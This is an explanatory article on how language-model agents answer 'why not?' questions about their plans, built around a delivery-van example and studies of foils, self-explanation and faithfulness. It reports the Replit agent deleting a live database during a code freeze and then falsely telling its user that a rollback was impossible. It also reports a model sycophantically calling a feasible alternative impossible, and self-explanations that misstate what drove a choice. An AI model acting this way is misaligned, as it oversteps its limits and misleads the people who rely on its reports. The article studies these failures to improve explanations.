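# How language-model agents answer "why not?" questions about their plans, and which answers hold up

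## What a "why not?" question asks and what a correct answer contains

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as commands, tool calls or bookings, and sees their results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, requires an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a high-level instruction without step-by-step guidance, and make substantial changes in its environment instead of only conversing with a user. Most such agents follow some sort of plan, a sequence of actions that should lead from the current state to the goal. Some write out the whole plan and wait for approval. Others decide as they go, and their plan is visible only afterwards, as the list of actions they took.

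People who question a plan tend to compare it with an alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed fifteen people plans from three planning problems in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), and about nine in ten of the 168 questions these people asked had the form "why A rather than B?". MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, already let its users ask "Why didn't you do X?" (Miller, *Contrastive Explanation*, 2018), and its answers came from explicit rules. By contrast, a language-model agent can answer any such question fluently without checking anything, so its answer may be false.

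A small delivery problem makes it possible to say exactly what "true" means. An agent plans the round of one van, which leaves depot D, serves customers A, B and C in some order, and returns to D. The drive takes 10 minutes between D and A, 15 between D and B, 20 between D and C, 10 between A and B, 10 between B and C, and 25 between A and C, the same in both directions. Stops take no time, and the van always drives the direct road from one stop to the next. (That last rule matters, since going from A to C by way of B would take only 20.) There are six possible tours:

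| Tour | Legs (minutes) | Total | Van reaches A at minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 | 50 | 10 |
| ACB | 10 + 25 + 10 + 15 | 60 | 10 |
| BAC | 15 + 10 + 25 + 20 | 70 | 25 |
| BCA | 15 + 10 + 25 + 10 | 60 | 50 |
| CAB | 20 + 25 + 10 + 15 | 70 | 45 |
| CBA | 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 | 50 | 40 |

The agent chose ABC. The user looks at the route and asks, "Why not C first?"

The fact is what the agent planned or did, here the tour ABC. The foil is the alternative the user has in mind, stated or implied. Miller (2017) took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. A foil is often less than a complete plan. For example, "C first" fits two tours, CAB and CBA. A condition like "C first" is called the foil constraint, and any complete plan that satisfies it is a foil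 plan.

### The implied "rather than"

A contrastive question sets a fact against a foil, and many philosophers and psychologists hold that all why-questions are contrastive. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) says that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan, where the same question can have different answers depending on the foil. If the question means "rather than beat Japan by conventional means", the answer is the number of lives that would have been lost taking the Pacific islands one by one. If it means "on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The bomb would not have been dropped if the two countries had not been at war, but the war does not answer the first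 version of the question because it is present in both the real and the imagined case.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes, as something close to a rule, that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has one when an equally dry country does not. India's failure to build up food reserves may explain that difference.

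The same rule applies to the van. The agent can answer "Why not B first?" by pointing out that the van would then have to drive the 25-minute road between A and C, which is in both B-first tours but not in ABC. Replying that the van has three customers to serve would be true but useless, because every tour serves all three.

Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil. People ask these questions out of curiosity and want to hear, step by step, how something came about. Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about a longer fact, "P and not Q". Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would take a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is far more than the person asking wants. Lipton seems plainly right about the users of an agent, since someone who asks "why not start at C?" does not want a history of the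 route. Van Bouwel and Weber's doubt hardly applies here, because a "why not?" question names at least part of its foil.

### Two questions in the same words

Someone who asks "Why didn't you put C first?" may want to know what led the agent to choose the order ABC, or what would have happened if it had put C first. These two questions are easy to conflate. For example, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, lists both in a single sentence as things a person might want to find out about a decision.

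The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial observer would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the person took to favour it and acted on. Miller makes a related distinction for AI, that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system made it.

Suppose the agent picked ABC because that was the order of the customers in the user's message. It could then give any of these replies to "Why not C first?":

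- "I followed the order of your list and did not look at any other." This is right about what led to the choice and silent about C.
- "Starting at C would take the same 50 minutes." This is right about C. As an account of the choice it would be false, because the agent never compared the two.
- "I compared the tours, and starting at C came out longer." This is wrong on both counts, and it is probably the most satisfying of the three to read.

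An answer can also be faithful but mistaken. If the agent had really estimated that starting with the farthest customer would add time, reporting that estimate would describe its reasoning accurately, even though the estimate was wrong.

Researchers have built systems for each question. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works on the first, for agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and preferences. In his running example, an agent goes to the kitchen for free coffee, which requires a staff card, and fetches its own card. Asked why it did not borrow a colleague's, it gives the two reasons its program acted on: it had its own card, and it prefers using its own. It does not say what would have happened with the colleague's card, and Winikoff says in a footnote that a hypothetical about something the agent did not do is a different sort of question.

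Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, take the opposite approach. To explain why a vehicle took road A, they suppose it had not, find that the trip would have taken longer, and give that as the explanation. They build this into a program that schedules hospital nurses, where breaking a staffing rule or ignoring a nurse's preference carries a penalty. The two questions are nearly the same there, because the scheduler picks its schedule by avoiding the same penalties used in the explanation.

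Nothing guarantees that a language model's explanation reflects how it reached its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model produces explanations of itself by the same process as its other output, without access to information about that process. As *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) uses the term, *decision explanation* requires more than plausible reasons, since a narrator who learned the decision only afterwards might write reasons that are just as plausible.

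Lipton gives a further reason to expect trouble with the first question, which is what would have had to be different beforehand for the agent to start at C. That question goes from an outcome back to its causes, and Lipton agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that such questions are much vaguer than ordinary forward ones. If Johnson had never trained, he would not have won the race, but if he had not won, almost anything earlier could have been different. With an agent, the difference might be the wording of the request, a wrong belief about a road or chance in sampling the model's output. The forward question, "What would have happened if the van had gone to C first?", has a definite answer that anyone can check with a map or by driving the route.

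The second question is also usually the one a user has to settle before approving a plan, so it is the main standard for judging answers below. The first still matters a lot to developers. An agent that got a 50-minute route by copying the order of a list will do badly when the list is in a worse order, and no correct statement about C would reveal that. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) similarly distinguishes explanations of the algorithm, for the people who build it, from explanations in terms of the problem, for the people who use the plan. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues that telling a user the rejected action had a worse score inside the planner is not a valid explanation unless someone translates the score into terms that mean something to the user.

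### The four verdicts

In the van's table, the routes that start with C are CAB, at 70 minutes, and CBA, at 50. CBA is ABC driven backwards and ties with it, so the correct answer to "Why not C first?" is that C first is equally good. The routes that start with B are BAC, at 70 minutes, and BCA, at 60, so the correct answer to "Why not B first?" is that the best such route takes 10 minutes longer than ABC.

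If the van must also reach A by minute 30, it can no longer visit C first, because CBA reaches A at minute 40 and CAB at minute 45. Of the tours that visit B first, BCA reaches A too late, at minute 50, but BAC reaches it at minute 25. BAC takes 70 minutes, so visiting B first is still worse, but now by 20 minutes.

If there were no deadline and the agent had chosen ACB, which takes 60 minutes, "Why not B second?" would lead to ABC or CBA, which both take 50. The foil is 10 minutes faster, so the only correct answer is that the user has found an improvement.

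A foil can be impossible, worse than the plan, equally good or better. The planning literature mostly works with the first three verdicts. For Chakraborti and colleagues, an explanation should let the user verify that the planner could not have produced the foil, or that the foil is equivalent or inferior to the plan. Fox and colleagues ask for a demonstration that the alternative prevents a valid plan or leads to one that is no better. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) holds that a planner's actions are justified by being better than, or at least no worse than, the ones the user would have chosen. These standards suit a planner that can prove its plan optimal. A language-model agent usually has no such proof, and if it treats every "why not?" as a request to defend itself, it will get the ACB case wrong each time. Krarup and colleagues do allow for a better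 foil, noting that a user may end up convinced that their own plan beats anything the planner produces.

Each verdict above rests on the best plan that contains the foil. *RouteExplainer* (2024), a system that answers why and why-not questions about vehicle routes, does the same. It keeps the route up to the disputed step, puts in the user's alternative, and takes the optimal route from there. This tests an idea fairly, but it doesn't always predict what a particular agent would do with it. A careless agent told to start at C might drive CAB and take 70 minutes. "C first is equally good" would then be true of the foil but false of how that agent carried it out. The difference is harmless in a problem with six tours, but it can be large in long tasks.

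Judging one plan better than another also requires a measure. Fox and colleagues point out that one plan may be longer but cheaper than another, so whoever answers has to work out which the user cares about. ABC and CBA tie on total driving time, but not on how long the customers wait. ABC reaches them at minutes 10, 20 and 30, which adds up to 60, and CBA at 20, 30 and 40, which adds up to 90, so going to C first is clearly worse for waiting time. From here on, the van's plans are compared by total driving time.

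### When an answer matches

An answer matches to the extent that its claims about the foil agree with what happens when someone carries the foil out. The comparison covers the verdict, the size of the difference, and the reason. The four replies below answer "Why not B first?" when there is no deadline at A.

| Reply | Verdict | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The van can't start at B." | wrong | none given | none given |
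| "It takes 20 minutes longer, because the van then has to drive between A and C." | right | wrong | right |
| "It takes 10 minutes longer, because B is farther from the depot than A." | right | right | wrong |
| "It takes 10 minutes longer, because the van then has to drive between A and C." | right | right | right |

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* that language models may call a user's alternative infeasible when it is feasible. They add that explanations are often vague even when they contain nothing false, mentioning constraints in general without identifying which ones rule out the alternative. By the standard used here, such a reply can be correct about feasibility but still give no reason.

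The 20 minutes in the second reply comes from moving B to the front and leaving the rest of the route unchanged, which gives BAC. A driver who wanted to start at B would take that route only if A had a deadline.

The third reply is harder to refute because B really is farther from the depot than A. But the two legs that touch the depot total 25 minutes in BCA and 30 in ABC, so BCA is faster on that part of the route. One way to test a reason is to remove it and check whether the difference disappears. If B were 10 minutes from the depot, as A is, BCA would still be 5 minutes slower than ABC. If instead the road between A and C took only 15 minutes, the two routes would tie, so the length of that road explains why BCA is slower.

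An impossible foil cannot be compared with the plan, so the answer must explain why it is impossible. For example, the van cannot reach A before minute 40 if it goes to C first, and the deadline at A is minute 30. Knowing this, the user can ask the customer at A for ten more minutes, whereas "that isn't possible" alone would give them little to act on.

The van example is simpler than most agent tasks in that every drive takes exactly the stated time. When an agent edits code or uses a website, the same alternative may succeed on one run and fail on the next. "What happens" is then a rate or an average, and an answer can match it more or less closely.

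### Ways of producing an answer

An agent can produce its answer in several ways, which differ greatly in how much computation they take and how much they rely on the model's own account.

A free-form answer takes the least work, because the agent writes it from the conversation alone. The agent can instead search the record of its own planning to find out whether it considered the foil and why it dropped it. It can have a model predict how the alternative would have gone, for instance a world model, which predicts what an environment will return after an action without running it. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) checks such models on the board game Diplomacy by replaying their plans in the real game engine. The agent can also give the problem to a solver, a program that finds a best plan for a formally stated problem or proves that none exists, and have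 it plan again under the foil constraint. Or it can run the alternative by making a fork (a copy of the environment and the conversation at the past decision point), taking the other action and following the rollout to the end of the task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this with agents that repair software.

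## Working out which alternative the user means

Suppose the agent has planned the tour ABC and shows the user only its start: "First stop: A." The user writes back, "Why not B?" Whatever method the agent goes on to use, it first has to settle which foil those words stand for, and then write that foil as a constraint. There are at least four candidates:

| What the user may mean | Foil constraint | True answer |
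|---|---|---|
| The van should start at B | B is the first stop | 10 minutes longer (BCA, 60) |
| A and B should change places | The tour is BAC | 20 minutes longer (70) |
| The van should serve B instead of A | B is a stop and A is not | Impossible, since the van has to serve all three |
| The van should serve B at all | B is a stop | It already does, at minute 20 |

All four answers in the right-hand column are true, but each user has only one of the alternatives in mind, and the other three answers will mislead them. A user who only wanted to swap A and B and is told "10 minutes longer" may edit the route by hand and get back 10 minutes later than expected.

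Miller describes another reading, in which the user is comparing two occasions. He calls the event on the other occasion a surrogate, to distinguish it from a foil. If the van went to B first yesterday, "Why not B?" may mean "Why not B, like yesterday?" Suppose the road between A and C took only 10 minutes yesterday, so that BCA took 45 minutes and beat ABC. Then the right answer is that the road has become slower. Planning a B-first tour for today would show how much time starting at B adds, but not what changed since yesterday.

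### Guessing an unstated foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that he did it because that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. In Winikoff's account, an agent answering a contrastive question still explains what it did, but gives only the reasons that bear on the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. If the agent picks the wrong foil, it gives the wrong reasons, as Sutton did.

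Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners work out a foil that nobody has stated. They wrote fifteen short scenes, three versions each of five situations, with the background changed between versions. In one situation, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The possible foils are that Frank opened it, that Sally left it shut, or that she turned on the air conditioning. In one version, Sally and Frank both want cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window, so the questioner presumably wants to know why Sally didn't turn it on. In another, only Frank wants cooler air and the window works better, so "Why Sally and not Frank?" is the more natural reading.

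Two hundred people in the United States took part, in four groups of about fifty. One group read the question and picked the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Another group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The other two groups knew that she had opened the window. One of them said which alternative was closest to that, and the other said what could have happened instead.

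Answers to "What could have happened instead?" predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Some of that lead probably comes from the wording, because the question is nearly a paraphrase of asking for the foil. Prior expectation was still a poor guide, because it predicted individual choices worse than treating the three foils as equally likely.

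The plan an agent has shown is part of the evidence about which alternative the user means. A user may have had no opinion about the van's first stop until the route appeared on the screen. Having seen the route, the user is more likely to mean whatever looks like the obvious alternative than the option the agent nearly chose or the smallest edit to its plan.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same scenes to four language models, fifty times each. They counted the scenes in which a model's most frequent choice of foil was also the most frequent choice among people:

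| Model | Scenes that match, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Picking at random would match in about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter, without room to reason, and all four are well behind current models, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do today.

The researchers also compared how the choices spread over the three foils, and this result is more worrying. They used cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives little weight to readings that people choose. Using half of the human participants to predict the other half gave a score of 0.86, while the four models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. All four did worse than giving each foil an equal chance, which would score 1.10. This is probably because a model gives the same letter almost every time, even for scenes where people disagree.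 If so, asking a model the same question repeatedly is a bad way to find out whether the question is ambiguous.

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly. That seems right, though users who know which alternative they mean often won't notice that they left it out.

### From the foil to a constraint

Once the agent has settled on a foil, it has to express the foil as a condition on plans. The most useful list of such conditions comes from Krarup and colleagues, who built it from the 168 questions in their study. The participants, who had no background in planning, watched animations of a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid, and wrote down every question they had.

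The instructions for the last two animations limited participants to questions about decisions in the plan, which must have raised the share of why-questions. But the first animation had no such limit, and 65 of its 67 questions were also why-questions. The table sorts the 151 contrastive questions about the plans by kind and gives an equivalent question for each kind about the van, whose plan is still ABC.

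| Kind of question | Number | Example | Foil constraint | Best tour that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | "Why drive from A to B?" | No leg from A to B | CBA, 50 |
| Why is that action not in the plan? | 17 | "Why not drive from A to C?" | A leg from A to C, anywhere | ACB, 60 |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | 35 | "After A, why B and not C?" | Go to A first, as planned, then to C | ACB, 60 |
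| Why in this order? | 10 | "Why B before C?" | C at some point before B | CBA, 50 |
| Why at this time? | 14 | "Why not reach B five minutes earlier?" | B by minute 15 | BCA, 60 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues, who explain degree plans to students, use only two kinds of constraint to represent questions. An "enforce" constraint requires something the plan lacks, and a "veto" constraint forbids something it contains. "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" becomes an enforce constraint that puts the course in that semester. More specific questions require a combination of the two.

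Some of the 75 questions in the top row were probably asked with a particular replacement in mind that nobody wrote down. When a participant named no alternative, Krarup and colleagues assumed it was simply not doing the action. They classed a question as "why this and not that" only if it named a replacement, as when one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Besch and Gerstenberg's participants also had not doing the action on their list, but they often had reason to prefer something else.

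Small differences in the constraint can change the verdict. If a user asks "Why drive from A to B?" and the constraint forbids only that direction, the result is a tie, because CBA drives the same road from B to A. A user who wanted the van off that road altogether needs a constraint that forbids both directions, which makes ACB and BCA the best tours, at 60 minutes.

The third and fourth rows differ in a similar way. Both put C before B, but one keeps the start of the plan fixed and the other lets the planner change everything, which makes a difference of 10 minutes. Which reading is correct depends on when the user asks. A user who asks while the van is parked at A can only want the start kept, whereas one who asks the evening before probably doesn't care.

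The same thing happens in Krarup and colleagues' example, a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, put two pallets on shelves in 20.0 minutes. The user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet. If Tom may load it at any point, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.5 minutes. If Tom has to load it at the moment when the original plan has him preparing a shelf, no plan exists, because both robots would then be holding pallets, and a robot holding a pallet can't prepare a shelf to put it on.

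Time windows are just as ambiguous. Krarup and colleagues consider Jerry unloading the second pallet between minute 11 and minute 13. One constraint allows Jerry to do this only within the window, and the planner satisfies it by giving the job to Tom, for a total of 23.5 minutes. Another requires Jerry to do it within the window, which is impossible. An agent that applies the first constraint when the user means the second will say that an impossible request adds three and a half minutes to the plan.

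A plan can also satisfy a constraint by adding an action that serves no purpose. When asked for a plan in which Tom prepares shelf 4, the planner had him prepare it and then carry on as before, so nothing used the shelf. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint, under which the action has to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan from 23.0 minutes to 29.0. It is hard to say which plan is the fairer test, because someone who proposes an action usually expects it to be useful but, as the researchers note, may only want to know whether the plan has room for it.

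All of these constraints depend on the user and the planner sharing a vocabulary of actions and objects. "Why did it take so long?" can't be translated directly into a constraint in Krarup and colleagues' system, although a user can approach it by adding constraints one at a time. A language-model agent that edits code or browses the web may have no fixed list of actions. For "Why not fix it in the parser?", the constraint has to be a test on the finished run, such as whether the agent changed the parser file. Many repairs would pass that test, including bad ones.

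### Splitting the work between a language model and a formal explainer

Users rarely phrase a question in the form of a taxonomy, so something has to translate. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give that job to language models and leave the reasoning about plans to conventional algorithms. Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, where the dinner and the match clash. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the system works as follows:

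1. A question translator, which is a language model, sorts the question into one of six types and identifies the goals it is about. Here the type is "how" and the goal is cooking dinner.
2. If the goal is new to the system, a second language model, the goal translator, writes it as a logical formula.
3. A formal explainer, which contains no language model, computes which sets of goals cannot go together and what the user would have to give up. Here it returns the match.
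4. An explanation translator, again a language model, puts the result into words: the parent would need to cancel the match.

Before giving the explainer's result, the system shows the user its interpretation of the question. This takes little extra work and lets the user catch a misidentified alternative before acting on the answer.

The type of question matters as well as the goal. "Can I cook dinner?" assumes that everything already in the plan stays, so the system answers that it is not possible. When asked "How can I cook dinner?", the system answers that the user would have to drop the match. An agent can therefore identify the foil correctly, misjudge the type of question, and report that something is impossible when it only requires giving up another part of the plan.

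Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 lay participants, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The 19 goals were worth different numbers of points, and there were 224 minimal sets of conflicting goals. A chat group of 66 could type questions freely or click on suggested ones, while a menu group of 65 chose from a fixed menu and got answers from templates. Out of a possible 27 points, the chat group averaged 20.8 and the menu group 20.5, a negligible difference, but the chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. An evaluator who collected only ratings would have concluded that free conversation was the better tool.

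The researchers also checked 100 of the chat group's questions by hand and found that the translator identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91. Most of the errors were in routing, where the translator either asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up and never called the explainer.

The 91% is encouraging for a small model (GPT-4.1-mini), but the conditions were easy. The researchers had switched off the goal translator so that everyone solved the same problem, which limited questions to the 19 goals already on the list and kept users from proposing their own foils. The system had also suggested about 62% of the chat group's questions. It offers suggestions because lay users in a pilot study had trouble coming up with questions.

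### When to ask back, and when to answer for several foils

An agent that is unsure which alternative the user means can ask, but models seldom do so on their own. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CONTRA*, using programming tasks whose descriptions left out something important. With a plain prompt that let them either ask or write the program, four models asked only 14% to 32% of the questions that the benchmark counts as necessary. An older method asks too often because it asks whenever several attempts at the program behave differently, which can happen because one of them has a bug. Only about 17% of its questions were useful.

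Fang and colleagues' own method asks a question only if the answer would change the result. For each candidate question, it writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question if the two groups give reliably different outputs on at least one input. The method found 35% to 44% of the necessary questions, and about 45% of the questions it asked were useful. The gain in working programs was small. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% passed the tests, compared with 62.5% under the plain prompt.

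Fang and colleagues tried this only on code, but the approach also applies easily to "why not?" questions. The agent lists the alternatives the user might plausibly mean, using the kinds of question in Krarup and colleagues' taxonomy as a checklist instead of relying on the model's first interpretation. It works out the answer for each and compares them. If a user asks "Why not use the road between A and C?", the direction is unclear, but the best tour using that road takes 60 minutes in either direction, so the agent doesn't need to ask which one the user meant.

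If the answers differ, whether the agent should give them all or ask which alternative the user means depends mostly on how long the answers take to compute and read. Solving the van's problem twice takes no noticeable time, and both results fit in a sentence. To "Why not C before B?" the agent can reply, "It makes no difference if the van drives the whole route backwards, and it takes 10 minutes longer if A stays first." The user then picks the relevant part and may learn of an option they had not considered. A clarifying question would have taken an extra turn and given the user less information.

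Asking the user is better when checking each foil takes many long agent runs, when there are too many readings to list, or when the choice between readings depends on something only the user knows, such as whether driving time or customers' waiting time matters more. The question should offer concrete alternatives ("Do you mean starting at B, or swapping A and B?"), because "Could you clarify?" leaves the user, who thought they had already been clear, to work out what was ambiguous.

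Users also narrow down the alternative they mean without being prompted. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, ten people saw the original and alternative plans side by side, with the differences highlighted. They asked an average of 5.1 questions each, and each question could build on the previous plan. This works only if the agent says which alternative it considered. A good reply to "Why not B?" might be: "The van visits B second, at minute 20. Starting at B would take 10 minutes longer." A user who wanted to swap A and B can see that the agent answered a different question, and ask again.

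## Asking the agent directly: free-form answers

The simplest way to answer "Why not C first?" is to let the agent reply on the spot. The model is given the conversation so far, including the request, the plan, any tool results and the question, and writes a reply that is likely to follow that text. It does this without trying the route that starts at C or calling a route planner. If the reply says "10 minutes longer", the user can't tell from it whether the model added up the legs or wrote the sort of figure that such replies usually contain.

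The agent may add up the legs before answering. Current models often reason at length before they reply, and with only six tours to compare, such a model would almost certainly list them and find the tie between ABC and CBA. A free-form answer can therefore be both correct and well reasoned. It goes wrong when the model picks an answer without adding up the legs, or when the conversation doesn't contain the fact needed to decide the question.

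### A question that suggests its own answer

Lera-Leri and colleagues give an example of a model that settled on an answer too early. One of their degree plans puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 of a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. They gave GPT-4o the plan and the subject data and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. The model replied that placing it there "would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects that are scheduled earlier in the plan".

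The table shows the two compulsory subjects that depend on Programming Fundamentals, and the earliest semester each could take if it moved.

| Subject | Runs in | Needs first | In the plan | If Programming Fundamentals moves to 3 | If it moves to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming Techniques | Spring | Programming Fundamentals | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Operating Systems Programming | Autumn | Programming Techniques or a similar spring subject | 5 | 5 | None left |

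With Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, both subjects stay where they are. Another subject has to move to keep every semester at 40 credits, but the researchers' solver found no conflict, and the resulting plan suits the student's target job as well as the original. The correct verdict was "equally good", but the model in effect answered "impossible".

The model's reason would have been correct for semester 4, because Programming Techniques would then move back to semester 6 and Operating Systems Programming would need a seventh semester. The two questions differ by one digit, and "prerequisites" sounds like an equally sensible answer to both.

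Lera-Leri and colleagues blame language models' tendencies to accept whatever a question assumes and to avoid contradicting the user, which researchers call sycophancy. "Why is it not in semester 3?" implies that there is a reason against semester 3, so giving one looks like answering the question, while replying that semester 3 would be just as good looks like disputing it.

These two habits can lead to different answers, though. A student who asks about semester 3 may well hope to hear that it is possible, and a model that only told students what they hoped to hear would have said yes. Here the assumption in the question seems to have had more influence. If the student had asked "Wouldn't semester 3 be better?", the model would probably have agreed just as readily, whether or not semester 3 was better. Its answer would then depend on how the question was phrased, even though the timetable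 was the same.

This is one example, and the researchers don't report how often it happens. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. A newer model that worked through the timetable would probably notice that semester 3 is free, because the prompt contained everything it needed.

### A rollback the agent called impossible

Better reasoning does not help if the agent does not have the deciding fact. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

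The alternative to accepting the loss was a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The article quotes what he wrote next: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

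Carrying out the foil showed that both the agent's verdict and its reason were wrong. Replit's own documentation contained the information the agent lacked. According to the technology site The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback as undoing edits by the user or the AI "as well as any database changes". Replit's current documentation also lists the database's contents among the things each checkpoint saves. The agent could have corrected itself by looking this up, but probably not by reasoning harder about the conversation.

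The agent also told Lemkin that it had deleted the database because it panicked when its queries came back empty. He could test its claim about the rollback by trying one, but he had no comparable way to test this explanation.

The most dangerous mistake a free-form answer can make is to say wrongly that something is impossible, because this discourages the user from trying it and discovering the mistake. A driver wrongly told that starting at C is faster finds out the same day, but someone who believes that a rollback can't work has no reason to try it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

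### Do a model's explanations predict its behaviour?

Larger studies have tested models' explanations of their own outputs, though mostly outside planning. Many of them measure counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions. For example, if a model says that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, a reader would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, its explanation has misled the reader.

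Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned seven public data sets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. They paired each question with a similar one from the same data that usually differed in one or two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models took the role of the reader. Each saw the first question and the tested model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

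The researchers' measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A reader who improves from 70% to 80%, for example, has removed 10 of 30 points of error, a gain of 33%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%, raising accuracy by about 4 to 11 points.

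Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. These explanations helped readers less than the model's own, even when a stronger model wrote them. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, however, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to drive straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though a clear answer to "Why not swerve?", did not govern its choice.

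The readers in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They took yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed them in seven ways. Language models generated some of the changes, and others followed principles from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than they literally say. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

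With explanations, a weaker language-model judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. Twenty-eight volunteers did a smaller version of the task with explanations from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth count this as a benefit, but a two-point difference among 28 people could easily be noise, and confidence rose far out of proportion to it. *From Plausible to Actionable* describes related findings in which explanations of wrong answers persuaded people. For a user deciding whether to drop an alternative, an explanation that adds confidence but not accuracy is worse than no explanation.

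### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A harder test has the model name a change to the input that would have changed its answer. *Why not?* questions often invite this kind of reply ("I would have started at C if A had been farther away"). *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds a trade-off between proposing a change that works and keeping it small. By default, models propose changes so large that the answer is bound to flip, like a bank telling a rejected loan applicant that an income of ten million would have been enough. The models did not spontaneously predict their own response to the changed input, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

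Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results from ten open models. Each model labelled a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then tried to change that label with as few edits as possible, and labelled the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits mostly stayed small. The task may have made this easier, since replacing a few words of praise is often enough to turn a positive review into a negative one.

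When the researchers had models identify the key reasons for their label before editing, the edits were smaller and more often involved words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's label less often. Asking an agent to think about its reasons first can therefore produce an explanation that looks better to people but describes the agent less accurately.

Agents' reports in the middle of a task have a similar problem. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four leading models of late 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the agent had to rate how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. One of its tools supposedly reset its internal state to a calm baseline, but did nothing.

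After using this tool, the agents rated their state 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models. The soothing description alone produced the drop, and in two of the four models it persisted even when Szeider told the agent to ignore such language and report only on task outcomes.

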